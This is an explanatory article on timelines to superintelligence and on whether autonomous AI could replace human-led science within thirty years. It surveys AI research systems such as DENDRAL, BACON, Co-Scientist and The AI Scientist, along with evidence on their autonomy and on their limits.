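# Timelines to superintelligence and whether autonomous AI could replace human-led science within thirty years

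## What the question asks and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been used in scientific research since the 1960s. Early programs solved narrow problems in chemistry or physics. Current systems read papers, write code, propose experiments and, in some laboratories, operate the equipment. In nearly all of this work, a person still chooses the question and judges the answer. Such research is human-led science, whatever tools people use. Autonomous AI science would be research in which the system itself chooses the question and judges the answer.

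Whether autonomous AI could replace human-led science within thirty years is a forecasting question about the period from 2026 to 2056. Thirty years before 2026, in February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won one game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. A related question is when, if ever, AI will become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A superintelligent system would presumably be a better scientist than any person, at least in the parts of science that consist of thinking.

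### Once round the research loop

Research is a cycle in which someone chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, designs a study and runs it, interprets the result, and chooses what to do next. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) gives a very simplified account of one example, the discovery of plastics that conduct electricity. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used an abnormally high concentration of chemicals, and a thin film formed. Shirakawa noticed the film and worked out the conditions under which it formed stably. He then worked with Alan MacDiarmid and Alan Heeger to find conditions that produced a conducting polymer.

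The first decision was to study the film at all, since a spoiled batch is normally thrown away. Researchers call this kind of judgement research taste, a sense of which questions are worth asking and which lines of work to drop. A study like Shirakawa's then needs a hypothesis, for instance that the excess concentration caused the film, and somebody has to decide which of several possible causes to take seriously. Designing the study means deciding which conditions to vary, over what range, and what would count as a good film. Running it takes physical work and equipment, and also a judgement about whether each run went as planned, which matters here because the film first came from a run that went wrong. Someone must then interpret the results by deciding whether a better film supports the hypothesis or comes from some uncontrolled factor. Finally, deciding to stop improving the film and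 study its conductivity again requires research taste.

Kitano interprets the case differently. He follows the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon in treating science as problem-solving, and he describes the intern's mistake as a random step outside the usual search range, followed by ordinary optimisation. A machine could take millions of such steps. He concedes that science is harder to search than a board game because the space of hypotheses is open-ended, its descriptions are often inaccurate, and testing a hypothesis usually requires an experiment. A further difficulty in his own example is that the random step succeeded because Shirakawa recognised what he was looking at.

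All the stages matter for the forecast, because a system that covers five of them but needs a person for the sixth is still an assistant. Ross King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that "any break in that loop returns the system to the status of a tool."

### The machines

Most recent research systems are built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables it to summarise papers, write and debug code, and suggest experiments, but it can also produce false statements and invented references in the same fluent prose. An agent is a language model connected to tools and run repeatedly so that it can carry out a task with many steps. It splits a goal into parts, searches for information, runs software, inspects the results and changes its plan. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks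 every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. It rejects a wrong step however persuasive the surrounding text is.

Two further terms describe levels of AI ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. Forecasters set that bar at different heights, so a date for AGI means little without the definition behind it. Superintelligence, which does not yet exist, lies well above AGI. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good, a British mathematician, argued that such a machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". A current petition against building superintelligence, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes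 it similarly, as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

Machines might be able to do a good deal of science before either AGI or superintelligence exists. King argues that science suits machines unusually well because its problems are narrow. A system working on a question in yeast genetics needs the relevant biology but not knowledge of unrelated subjects such as politics. He also argues that scientists don't have to deal with nature trying to deceive them, as opponents in business or war may. But a problem is narrow only once somebody has chosen it, and King says people are still better at choosing important questions.

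### Assistance and autonomy

King sorts scientific AI into four classes:

- A scientific assistant supports particular activities, such as literature search, data analysis or coding, under close human direction.
- An agentic scientific system plans and carries out a computational study of many steps. It may go all the way from an idea to a written report, but it need not touch the physical world.
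- In a self-driving laboratory an algorithm selects experiments, robots run them, and the results determine the next selection, all within a domain that people have defined.
- An AI Scientist combines scientific knowledge, hypotheses, experimental design, execution and interpretation, and revises its hypotheses or theories as results come in.

These classes overlap, and King defines the last one, the AI Scientist, strictly. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, has contributed to a public database of more than 200 million predicted structures. King does not call it an AI Scientist, because people set its problem, chose its training data and decided what would count as success. He also does not call a language model an AI Scientist merely because it has written a research paper.

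An AI Scientist in this sense may still work under close human control, so King grades autonomy separately, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculates or searches on request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
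| 2 | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly |
| 3 | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Specify the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | Forms its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses and pursues them within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
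| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process |

Levels 0 to 2 count as assistance. A level 3 system closes the loop mechanically, but a person has still picked the question, so the science remains human-led. An autonomous AI scientist, which completes the whole loop without a person directing the steps, starts at level 4. People still set the goals at level 4, as a foundation does when it funds malaria research, but goals that broad leave almost every scientific decision open.

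The scale measures how much people intervene, not how good the work is. King points out that important discoveries can come from systems at level 3, and that the results of a fully autonomous one can be unimportant or mistaken. A forecast of greater autonomy therefore does not imply better science.

### Three readings of "replace"

People who disagree about whether AI will replace scientists may have different claims in mind. The weakest claim, the narrow reading, is that AI can complete the loop alone in some field. One success would establish it, but much depends on what counts as a field. A robot in the 2000s already chose and ran its own experiments on yeast, but only within a single family of growth experiments that its designers had specified. The claim becomes interesting when the field is something like organic chemistry or number theory and the system picks its own questions.

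On the majority reading, most new results in most fields come from research that no person directed. This is closest to the ordinary meaning of "replace", and it is a much larger claim because it depends on cost, equipment and institutions as well as ability. Laboratories can't be copied as easily as software. King warns that a million agents generating hypotheses could create a backlog of hypotheses to verify without speeding up science. People might also keep control of research that machines could do well on their own, but that would not change the answer, because the question is whether AI could replace human-led science.

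Under the redundancy reading, adding a person no longer improves the result. King cites some evidence on this from outside science, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than the person alone but significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Losses were most common in decision tasks, gains were more likely in open-ended creative work, and people helped more where they were better than the AI to begin with. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in their 1997 rematch, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people and programs play as teams. King argues that the human contribution to these teams, valuable while the programs were weak, may become neutral or harmful as the programs improve.

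Chess and the laboratory tasks in the meta-analysis have clear scores, but much of science does not, so neither settles when scientists would become redundant. They do show that people can become redundant in one task and not in another. AI could also meet the majority reading without making scientists redundant, or make them redundant without meeting it. Cheap autonomous systems might produce most of the world's results while a good scientist still improved any project she joined. Or people might add nothing in a field and still run it for decades.

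### From DENDRAL to the Nobel Turing Challenge

The first notable attempt to automate part of the loop was DENDRAL, which began at Stanford University in the 1960s. It was designed to work out the structure of an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into. The program generated candidate structures that fitted the data and threw out those that conflicted with rules supplied by expert chemists. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned new rules from examples. DENDRAL reached expert level at this one job, and King calls it the world's first expert system, meaning a program that applies specialists' knowledge in explicit form.

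BACON, which Pat Langley started in the 1970s and developed with Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon, looked for laws in columns of numbers. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program, and they describe the core of its first version as one rule of thumb applied over and over. If one quantity rises while another falls, multiply them. If they rise or fall together, divide. Their example uses three invented planets, with distance from the sun D and orbital period P:

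| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the rule calls for the ratio D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the next step is to multiply it by D, giving D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the two are multiplied in turn. Their product, D³/P², is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that a later version also recovered the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law.

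Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, a historical critique of BACON, thinks the program's makers had done most of the discovery work beforehand. They admitted that the planetary figures "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly", although a later version used figures for the real planets with a margin for error. For the law of refraction, which relates the sines of two angles, they told the program to examine the sines. Heeffer also found that a quadratic formula perfectly fits Ptolemy's refraction tables, which were the main authority for many centuries. Given those tables, an early version of BACON with a curve-fitting module should have found that formula and missed the true law. An experiment with human subjects supports his view. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people worked on Kepler's data without knowing what the numbers stood for, and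 four of them found the law. Once someone has picked out the right two columns of data, as BACON's makers did for it, a very simple program and a fair number of people can evidently find the law.

These programs worked on data that people had already collected. Żytkow and colleagues first put an AI system in direct control of laboratory equipment in 1990, and King's group later built the robot scientists Adam, for yeast genetics, and Eve, for drug screening. Language models then widened the range of tasks. In 2023, Coscientist combined language models with web search, code execution and laboratory automation to plan and perform chemistry. In 2024, The AI Scientist took machine-learning studies from idea to manuscript, and in 2026 Co-Scientist and Robin applied teams of agents to biomedical hypotheses. King judges that most such systems still depend on human-defined objectives, curated data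 and restricted environments.

The field has an explicit target, the Nobel Turing Challenge. Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and chief executive at Sony AI, first posed it in 2016, according to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, which also reports that some researchers doubt whether autonomous AI scientists are possible or even desirable. Kitano's 2021 version aims to develop AI Scientists that carry out research autonomously, make major discoveries and "win a Nobel Prize by 2050", six years before the thirty-year window closes. The prize symbolizes the quality of the work. He sets the goals of building a system that makes discoveries at scale and with a high degree of autonomy, and one that chooses research topics strategically and can explain the value of what it finds. He also says the challenge does not imply that machines will make all major discoveries, so success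 would establish a demanding version of the narrow reading without settling the majority reading.

King writes that "progress is ahead of schedule." He knows the systems as well as anyone, but he has also spent two decades building them, and his roadmap gives no dates for its milestones, so the claim can't be checked against it. The claim is more believable for Kitano's first goal than for his second. King's survey finds that no current system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist, and that these systems rarely determine on their own which problems are important.

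## Choosing the question to study

Choosing a question involves several decisions, and AI systems have taken over some of them sooner than others. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) distinguishes setting the research area, formulating a specific question within it, and selecting which results to show. In the best-known demonstrations of AI research, people set the area and selected which results to show, while the system generated the ideas.

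Most systems choose a question within a research area in roughly the same way. A person defines the scope, using anything from one sentence to a stack of papers. A language model writes a batch of candidate questions or hypotheses, usually after searching the literature. It then discards those that have already been answered, that can't be tested with the data or equipment available, or whose answer follows from the definitions. Another model, or another copy of the same model with different instructions, criticises the rest. Finally, the system ranks the candidates by scoring them or comparing them in pairs. The ranking matters because a model can write hypotheses far faster than anyone can test them.

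A literature search can show that someone has already published an idea, but it can't confirm that the idea is new. It also misses paywalled work and failed experiments that never reached a journal.

### Co-Scientist and its tournament of hypotheses

Google built Co-Scientist on its Gemini language models to propose hypotheses for a goal that a scientist sets. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, explain how it works. The scientist describes the goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, ideas or hundreds of papers. The system turns this into a plan with criteria for a good hypothesis, which by default include plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. Several agents, all running on the same language model but with different instructions, then work in a cycle:

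1. A generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses. One of its methods is to simulate a debate among experts and keep the hypothesis that emerges.
2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis, first without a web search, to discard the plainly bad ones quickly, and then with one. It also splits a hypothesis into its assumptions, checks each separately, and judges whether the hypothesis depends on any that turn out to be wrong.
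3. A ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs and a language model picks the better one. High-ranked pairs get a simulated debate of several turns, and lower-ranked pairs get a single comparison.
4. An evolution agent rewrites the leading hypotheses by combining them, simplifying them or filling gaps in their reasoning.
5. A meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

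The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points and gains or loses points after each match, with larger changes for unexpected results. Under the usual chess formula, a hypothesis rated 200 points above its opponent should win about three matches in four. Across 203 research goals, the ratings kept rising as the system used more computing time. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually rated higher than the best guesses of the experts who set the goals. But a language model decides the matches, so rising ratings may partly show that the later hypotheses are the kind a language model tends to pick.

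Human judgement gave a weaker result. On 11 of those goals, the experts ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (most preferred) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5. The experts also gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues say that evaluations this small can't support reliable conclusions.

### What happened in the laboratory

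The laboratory tests are better evidence, though people made many of the choices in them. Co-Scientist searched a list of approved drugs for ones that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of its 30 top-ranked candidates for testing, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. There was already evidence for some of these drugs. One of the three, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit in a clinical trial in leukaemia patients, although Co-Scientist proposed using it at a different stage of treatment.

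The team then asked the system for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in preclinical work. Experts again picked from the ranked list, choosing three drugs this time, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line and at 180 nanomolar in the non-leukaemia control cells, the 18-fold gap that Gottweis and colleagues emphasise. Two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was less potent against them than against the control cells. The system's novelty review rated the idea moderately novel, because researchers had already explored the drug's target in this cancer.

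For liver fibrosis, a scarring disease, experts selected three of Co-Scientist's proposed targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. Gary Peltz, the scientist who ran the experiments, chose two other drugs himself, and neither showed any benefit (Google DeepMind, 2026). With only five drugs, the comparison is weak evidence of who chooses better. Google DeepMind also notes that a handful of papers had already linked one of the successful drugs to liver fibrosis, so finding it was useful but closer to a very good literature search than to a new idea.

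In the third test, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain stretches of DNA that carry genes for antibiotic resistance spread to many bacterial species. The puzzle was that this DNA encodes the head of a virus but not the tail, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues had found that the DNA uses tails from various viruses that infect bacteria, but they had not yet published the finding. Co-Scientist took two days to produce the same explanation as its top-ranked hypothesis.

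Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that a pending patent had kept the finding out of print, so the system could not have looked it up. But the system received Costa's research question, introduction and list of references. People who knew the answer had therefore framed the problem and picked the relevant reading, which may have narrowed the search a good deal. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons that she was not surprised that AI can combine existing information into new knowledge, and called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

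The team's own account, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, gives a stronger reason to think the hypotheses had value. Some of the system's top five hypotheses opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories, which restating known work would be unlikely to do. The comparison of two days with years of human work is less impressive than it looks, because those years included working out what to ask and running the experiments, neither of which Co-Scientist did. According to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the scientists had been thinking about the topic for over ten years and deliberately set a question they had already explored in the laboratory.

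In all three tests, people chose the problem. In the two drug studies, they also chose which hypotheses to test experimentally. That puts Co-Scientist at about level 2 on King's scale of autonomy. Its makers at Google intend this, and Nature Asia (2026) reports that they and the makers of Robin both say a scientist would always be involved.

### When the agent writes its own question

Fujimura's experiment left more of the choice of question to the machine. It used an ordinary coding agent on a laptop, with the language models running as hosted services. The agent's written instructions never included a specific question. The instructions about the research area kept changing during the 13 development runs that preceded the final system. Five of those runs show how far the agent's questions followed the instructions.

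| What the instructions said about the area | What the agent proposed | What it chose to study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Two mathematical questions | A version of the birthday problem in probability |
| Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | 9 of 16 candidates about AI or AI tools | Errors in the tools coding agents use to edit files |
| Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | 16 of 19 about AI behaviour or research practice | Whether results that support a hypothesis make AI agents check less |
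| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | 9 of 15 about computer systems | Savings from storing intermediate results |
| Any field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | 14 of 15 about societal problems | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in drinking water |

When given no research area, the agent finished in about 12 minutes, though it had three hours. In the run on storing intermediate results, 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data. The instructions had limited the agent's own storage and computing, and it apparently took its topics from those limits. The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because the model and its environment stayed the same. But other parts of the instructions changed along with the hint, so Fujimura treats the shift as an observation, not a controlled result.

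The final procedure is designed to push the agent past its first ideas. The agent writes down three obvious questions, which can score no more than 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness. It then lists at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later and looks for people in other fields who could now make a judgement they couldn't make before. From this it writes at least twelve more questions. It checks, among other things, that each question needs the new technology and that public data could settle it. A different model criticises the top five without seeing their scores. The agent then adds up its own marks for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, narrows any question that looks infeasible, and picks the one with the highest total.

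All five final runs went from an open instruction to a finished paper without human research advice. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment, and took between 33 and 72 minutes to choose. The critic never changed which question an agent chose, but in every run it changed how the agent measured or compared things. Four of the five studies used the same kind of data, numerical summaries of satellite images, and two of them used the same inventory of American wetlands. No run had access to another, so the similarity must come from the procedure, the model or both. A rule that requires new technology, open data and a public answer to check against leaves few convenient datasets.

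These runs arguably come close to King's level 4, since the agents formed their own questions within a broad domain. It is harder to say whether the questions were good, because only AI systems have judged them. Two models that had taken no part in the research, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed every paper twice. On a ten-point scale, Gemini's scores averaged 5.4 and Muse's averaged 4.1. They disagreed most about a study of temperature forecasts. Gemini scored it 6 both times and recommended only slight revisions, while Muse scored it 4 both times and rejected it once. Both models rated novelty and generality low, and in 19 of 20 reviews they found the main answer partly predictable from the study's design.

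Nobody has checked these marks against human decisions, and the 20 reviews cover only five papers, so they amount to far fewer than 20 independent opinions. Fujimura also decided to count the pilot run only after seeing three later results, and discloses this as a departure from the registered plan. An AI model drafted the paper from the project's records, under Fujimura's direction and review. The paper is still critical of the system, and identifies choosing a question "whose answer matters and is not fixed by the design" as its weakest point.

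### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran a study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. Experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of other experts, but slightly less feasible. The result was encouraging for automated research, but the ideas had not yet been carried out. In 2025 the same three researchers published *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, which compared the outcomes once the ideas were put into practice. According to Fujimura, the AI's advantage disappeared.

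One possible explanation is that an idea can look novel because people who know the field have quietly ruled it out. Whatever the cause, the reversal makes it risky to trust novelty scores that experts give before anyone has done the work, such as Co-Scientist's 3.64 out of 5. The reversal is weaker evidence about current systems. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a scope but no ideas. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, they argue that a limitation measured on one model tells us about that model on that date. This is a fair objection to using the 2025 result as a forecast, but it doesn't address the problem with the 2024 ratings, which scored ideas that nobody had yet tried.

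### Lending a machine one researcher's taste

A team could copy a person's research taste instead of waiting for a system to develop its own. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for research on four-legged robots that learn in simulation to cross a room full of obstacles. An earlier version proposed its own experiments but drifted into small refinements of whatever was already scoring best. The new version includes a program called kkanbu, which stores one researcher's views on what is worth knowing, which arguments are persuasive and which kinds of tuning are dull. Other agents consult it when they decide what to read, what to test, how to probe a result and what to pursue next.

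The team ran the system with and without kkanbu on the same eleven lines of research to find out what the stored taste added. Before each experiment, both versions had to write down a prediction and what would count against it, and could not change either afterwards.

| | With stored taste | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Completed experiments whose hypothesis failed | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
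| Best score from a trained controller | 88.48 | 90.96 |
| Best score after adding a filter to a trained controller | 92.43 | none tried |
| Experiments on adapting a controller after training | 5 | 0 |

(The score is a success rate out of 100 that gives extra weight to crowded rooms.)

The stored taste did not produce better trained robots. Neither version drifted, which Zhang and colleagues credit to the fixed predictions. The versions differed in where they looked for improvements. Only the version with kkanbu tried adjusting a controller after training, which led to a safety filter that raised one controller's score by 4.89 points. That version also carried lessons from one line of research to another. Without kkanbu, the system worked out separately in about seven lines that the training demonstrations never showed the robot sidestepping, before it acted on this in one of them and produced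 the 90.96 result.

kkanbu also made expensive mistakes. Its numerical predictions were often wrong, and its hypotheses succeeded no more often than those of the version without it. The comparison has a serious flaw as well, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge: a different researcher operated each version, so the differences could come from the operators. Both versions also worked from instructions that already contained much of the same researcher's taste, and this probably made the measured effect smaller. The study is reasonable evidence that a system can apply a person's taste. It says little about whether a system can acquire good taste, since somebody had already decided whose views to store.

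### Can taste be learned?

Dan Cohen, who writes the newsletter *Humane Ingenuity*, gives an example that supports King's view that people are still better at choosing important questions. Benoît Mandelbrot's 1967 paper was titled "How Long Is the Coast of Britain?". The measured length keeps growing as the map gets more detailed, and the question gave rise to a new field of mathematics. A screening step like those above might well have rejected it as already answered, because it looks like something to look up in an atlas.

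In *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) argue from their own work that AI is adding to human creativity in these fields, not displacing it. This describes how people use the tools now. Showing that taste cannot be learned by a machine would require explaining what people learn it from and why a machine could not learn from the same thing. People seem to acquire it by working alongside good researchers, watching projects fail and seeing which results last. The published record contains few abandoned projects or negative results, so a model trained on papers is mostly exposed to questions that worked out. This is a good reason to expect slow progress, but laboratories could record their failures, and Zhang and colleagues' system already does.

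A more basic difficulty is that it takes a long time to find out whether a choice was right. A chess program learns within the hour whether it has won, but *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* notes that an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate. Researchers could avoid the wait by training a model only on texts from before 2005, for example, asking it to rank the open questions of that year, and comparing its ranking with what proved important by 2025. They would have to keep every later text out of the training data, or the model would be remembering the answers. They would also need a measure of importance, and citations partly measure fashion. Even then, the test could not reward a model for picking a question as good as Mandelbrot's if nobody had gone on to study it.

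In a better test, an AI system and a group of researchers would each commit to a list of questions in the same field, with equal budgets. Judges who didn't know the source of each question would compare the results five and ten years later. If the system's questions did as well across several fields, it would be hard to maintain that taste can't be learned. If successive generations of models kept doing worse despite having better records to learn from, the sceptics' position would look much stronger. None of the studies above comes near this. The closest is the execution test by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, which measured whether ideas worked, not whether they mattered years later.

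If it takes ten years to learn which questions were important, an AI system would get only about three rounds of feedback in the thirty years to 2056. Feedback comes faster in machine learning and parts of mathematics, so a system might acquire taste there first. It's unclear whether that taste would carry over to ecology or medicine, where a good question can take a career to produce results.

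## Designing, running and revising studies on a computer

Machine learning is probably the easiest science to automate from end to end, because its experiments are computer programs. A system can write a study, run it, read the error messages and try again within an hour, with no samples to prepare and no equipment to book. If AI can't do research without direction in machine learning, it is unlikely to do so in a biology laboratory.

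### One run of The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist comes from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers in Britain and Canada. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, follow one of its runs from the idea to the review. People first gave the system a template, a short working program that trains a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. This model was tiny and produced flat patterns of dots, including a dinosaur and a pair of crescent moons. The run then went as follows:

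1. **Idea.** A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, proposed one idea after another, with its earlier ideas in view. In the sixth round it suggested splitting the network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail, with a learned weight to balance them. It gave the idea 9 out of 10 for interest and 8 for novelty, searched a database of papers, and marked the idea as new.
2. **Code.** A coding assistant called Aider planned the experiments and rewrote the template. Whenever a program crashed, Aider received the error message and had up to four attempts at a repair.
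3. **Experiments.** After each experiment, the system wrote notes in a journal and planned the next one, up to five times. In this run it redesigned the part that sets the weight after poor early results.
4. **Figures.** It edited the plotting code and added a new kind of plot, which showed how the weight shifted as the noise came off.
5. **Paper.** It filled in a blank conference paper section by section, looked up references and fixed the typesetting errors. The result was 11 pages long and cited nine works.
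6. **Review.** Another language model, following a leading conference's instructions to reviewers, scored the paper 5 and recommended rejection. Papers that the conference accepts average about 6.

The numbers in the paper's main table matched the experimental logs. On the dinosaur dataset, error fell from 0.989 to 0.862, a 12.8% reduction. On the crescents dataset, error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper called this a "3.3% improvement". The paper also named the wrong graphics processors, though the system had no way to identify the ones used.

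A mistake in the code mattered more. The local branch was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input, but the program used only two of the four enlarged values, so it enlarged nothing. The results improved anyway. Lu and colleagues suspect the two branches learned to specialise, but the paper doesn't explain why. The automated reviewer asked for more detail about the enlargement but did not find the error. The system had completed every step and produced a real improvement, but its explanation was doubtful. Lu and colleagues compare the system to an early-career researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not know why it worked.

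On this template, 51 ideas became 38 papers for about $250, or less than $7 each. The usual cost across models and topics was $10 to $15 per paper. The automated reviewer gave the 38 papers an average score of 3.82.

### From the template to a workshop

The next version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), no longer needed a template. The system writes its own starting code and then searches a tree of experiments. It runs several versions at once, marks those that crash or produce unreadable figures as faulty, and branches out from the others, usually starting with the most promising. It does this in four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove one component at a time to see which matter. After each stage, a language model picks one version to carry forward.

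With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The other two scored too low. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so about two out of three ordinary papers would have been accepted. The main conference accepted 32%, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for it.

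People made several choices during the experiment. They gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about twenty ideas. They then changed its instructions to encourage practical applications, and it produced about twenty more. They chose three of these ideas, ran each several times, and submitted the best manuscript from each set. Nobody edited the code, results or text. Yamada and colleagues compare the selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. They argue, fairly, that the selected papers would have existed without it, among many others. But the experiment was designed to test whether the system could get one paper through review, and it didn't measure how often an unselected paper would succeed.

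The successful paper used invented arithmetic problems to test a way of training networks to handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the method didn't help. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could seriously distort the results because a network can score well on problems it was trained on. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap. The paper also describes one of its figures incorrectly, and another figure contradicts its claims.

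Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Nature* as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. The paper repeats the earlier workshop result and mainly adds evidence that the generated papers improve with newer language models and more computing per paper. The template-free version typically takes from several hours to more than 15 hours per run. Common failures still include naive ideas, wrong implementations and inaccurate citations.

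The evidence of improvement comes from an automated reviewer, which Lu and colleagues checked against real conference decisions. On papers from 2025, too recent to be in its training data, it matched human reviewers on balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers), but it made the opposite kind of mistake from human reviewers.

| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
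|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Share of good papers it turns down | 52% | 17% |
| Share of poor papers it lets through | 17% | 52% |

("Good" and "poor" here mean accepted and rejected by the conference. The human figures come from a different conference, so the comparison is inexact.)

A lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly, so the trend may well be real. But a reviewer that accepts half of the poor papers isn't much use as a filter for a system that produces papers by the dozen.

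Intology reports that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language research, accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, doubt that such acceptances prove much. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

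### Why a fixed score leads to small refinements

Another approach is to judge a system's research by a test score instead of a reviewer. Machine-learning papers usually report a method's score on a standard test, and a system can try to beat that score. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) built AutoSOTA to do this (SOTA stands for "state of the art", the best result so far). Given a published paper, its eight agents find the code and data, repair the code until it roughly reproduces the reported result, and then propose and test changes. One agent looks for invalid gains, such as those from test answers leaking into training.

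AutoSOTA improved on the published method in 105 papers, by nearly 10% on average, and took about five hours per paper. Li and colleagues selected the papers from eight leading conferences, keeping only those with usable public code and affordable experiments. The gains are probably a little overstated, because picking the best of many variants favors lucky results. Even so, a system that can reproduce other people's research code for a hundred papers is useful, because that work is tedious and often fails.

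People had already chosen the problem, the method and the measure of success in all 105 cases. Systems that optimise a fixed score also tend to end up adjusting settings instead of developing new designs. Suppose that changing a setting takes one trial and gains half a point one time in four, an average of 0.125 points per trial. Suppose also that a new design gains five points one time in ten, but needs eight trials of debugging and tuning before it gets a fair comparison, an average of about 0.06 points per trial. A system that spends each trial where it expects the largest gain will keep adjusting settings. If it also discards whatever scores below the current best, it will probably drop the new design after the first or second trial, because a new method usually scores worse than a well-tuned old one until it has been debugged and tuned.

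Li and colleagues recognise this danger. They write that it is harder to balance exploring new ideas against exploiting known ones when each trial takes so many resources, and they report cases in which AutoSOTA changed a model's architecture or algorithm. It also helps if a system pursues several lines of work at once, or writes down its predictions before each experiment, as the robot-learning system with the stored research taste did.

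Optimising for a fixed objective can still produce original results. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself, with winning as the only goal. One of its moves against Lee was so strange that professionals thought the operator had made a mistake. Dharna, Lu and colleagues present that move as evidence that optimisation can create new knowledge in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). But a program can play millions of games of Go quickly, and winning is exactly what the players want. In machine learning research, a trial can take hours, and a score on a standard test is only a proxy for a better understanding of the problem. Dharna and colleagues warn that when the objective is imprecise, such methods "often give you what you asked for but not what you wanted".

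### Six days on somebody else's question

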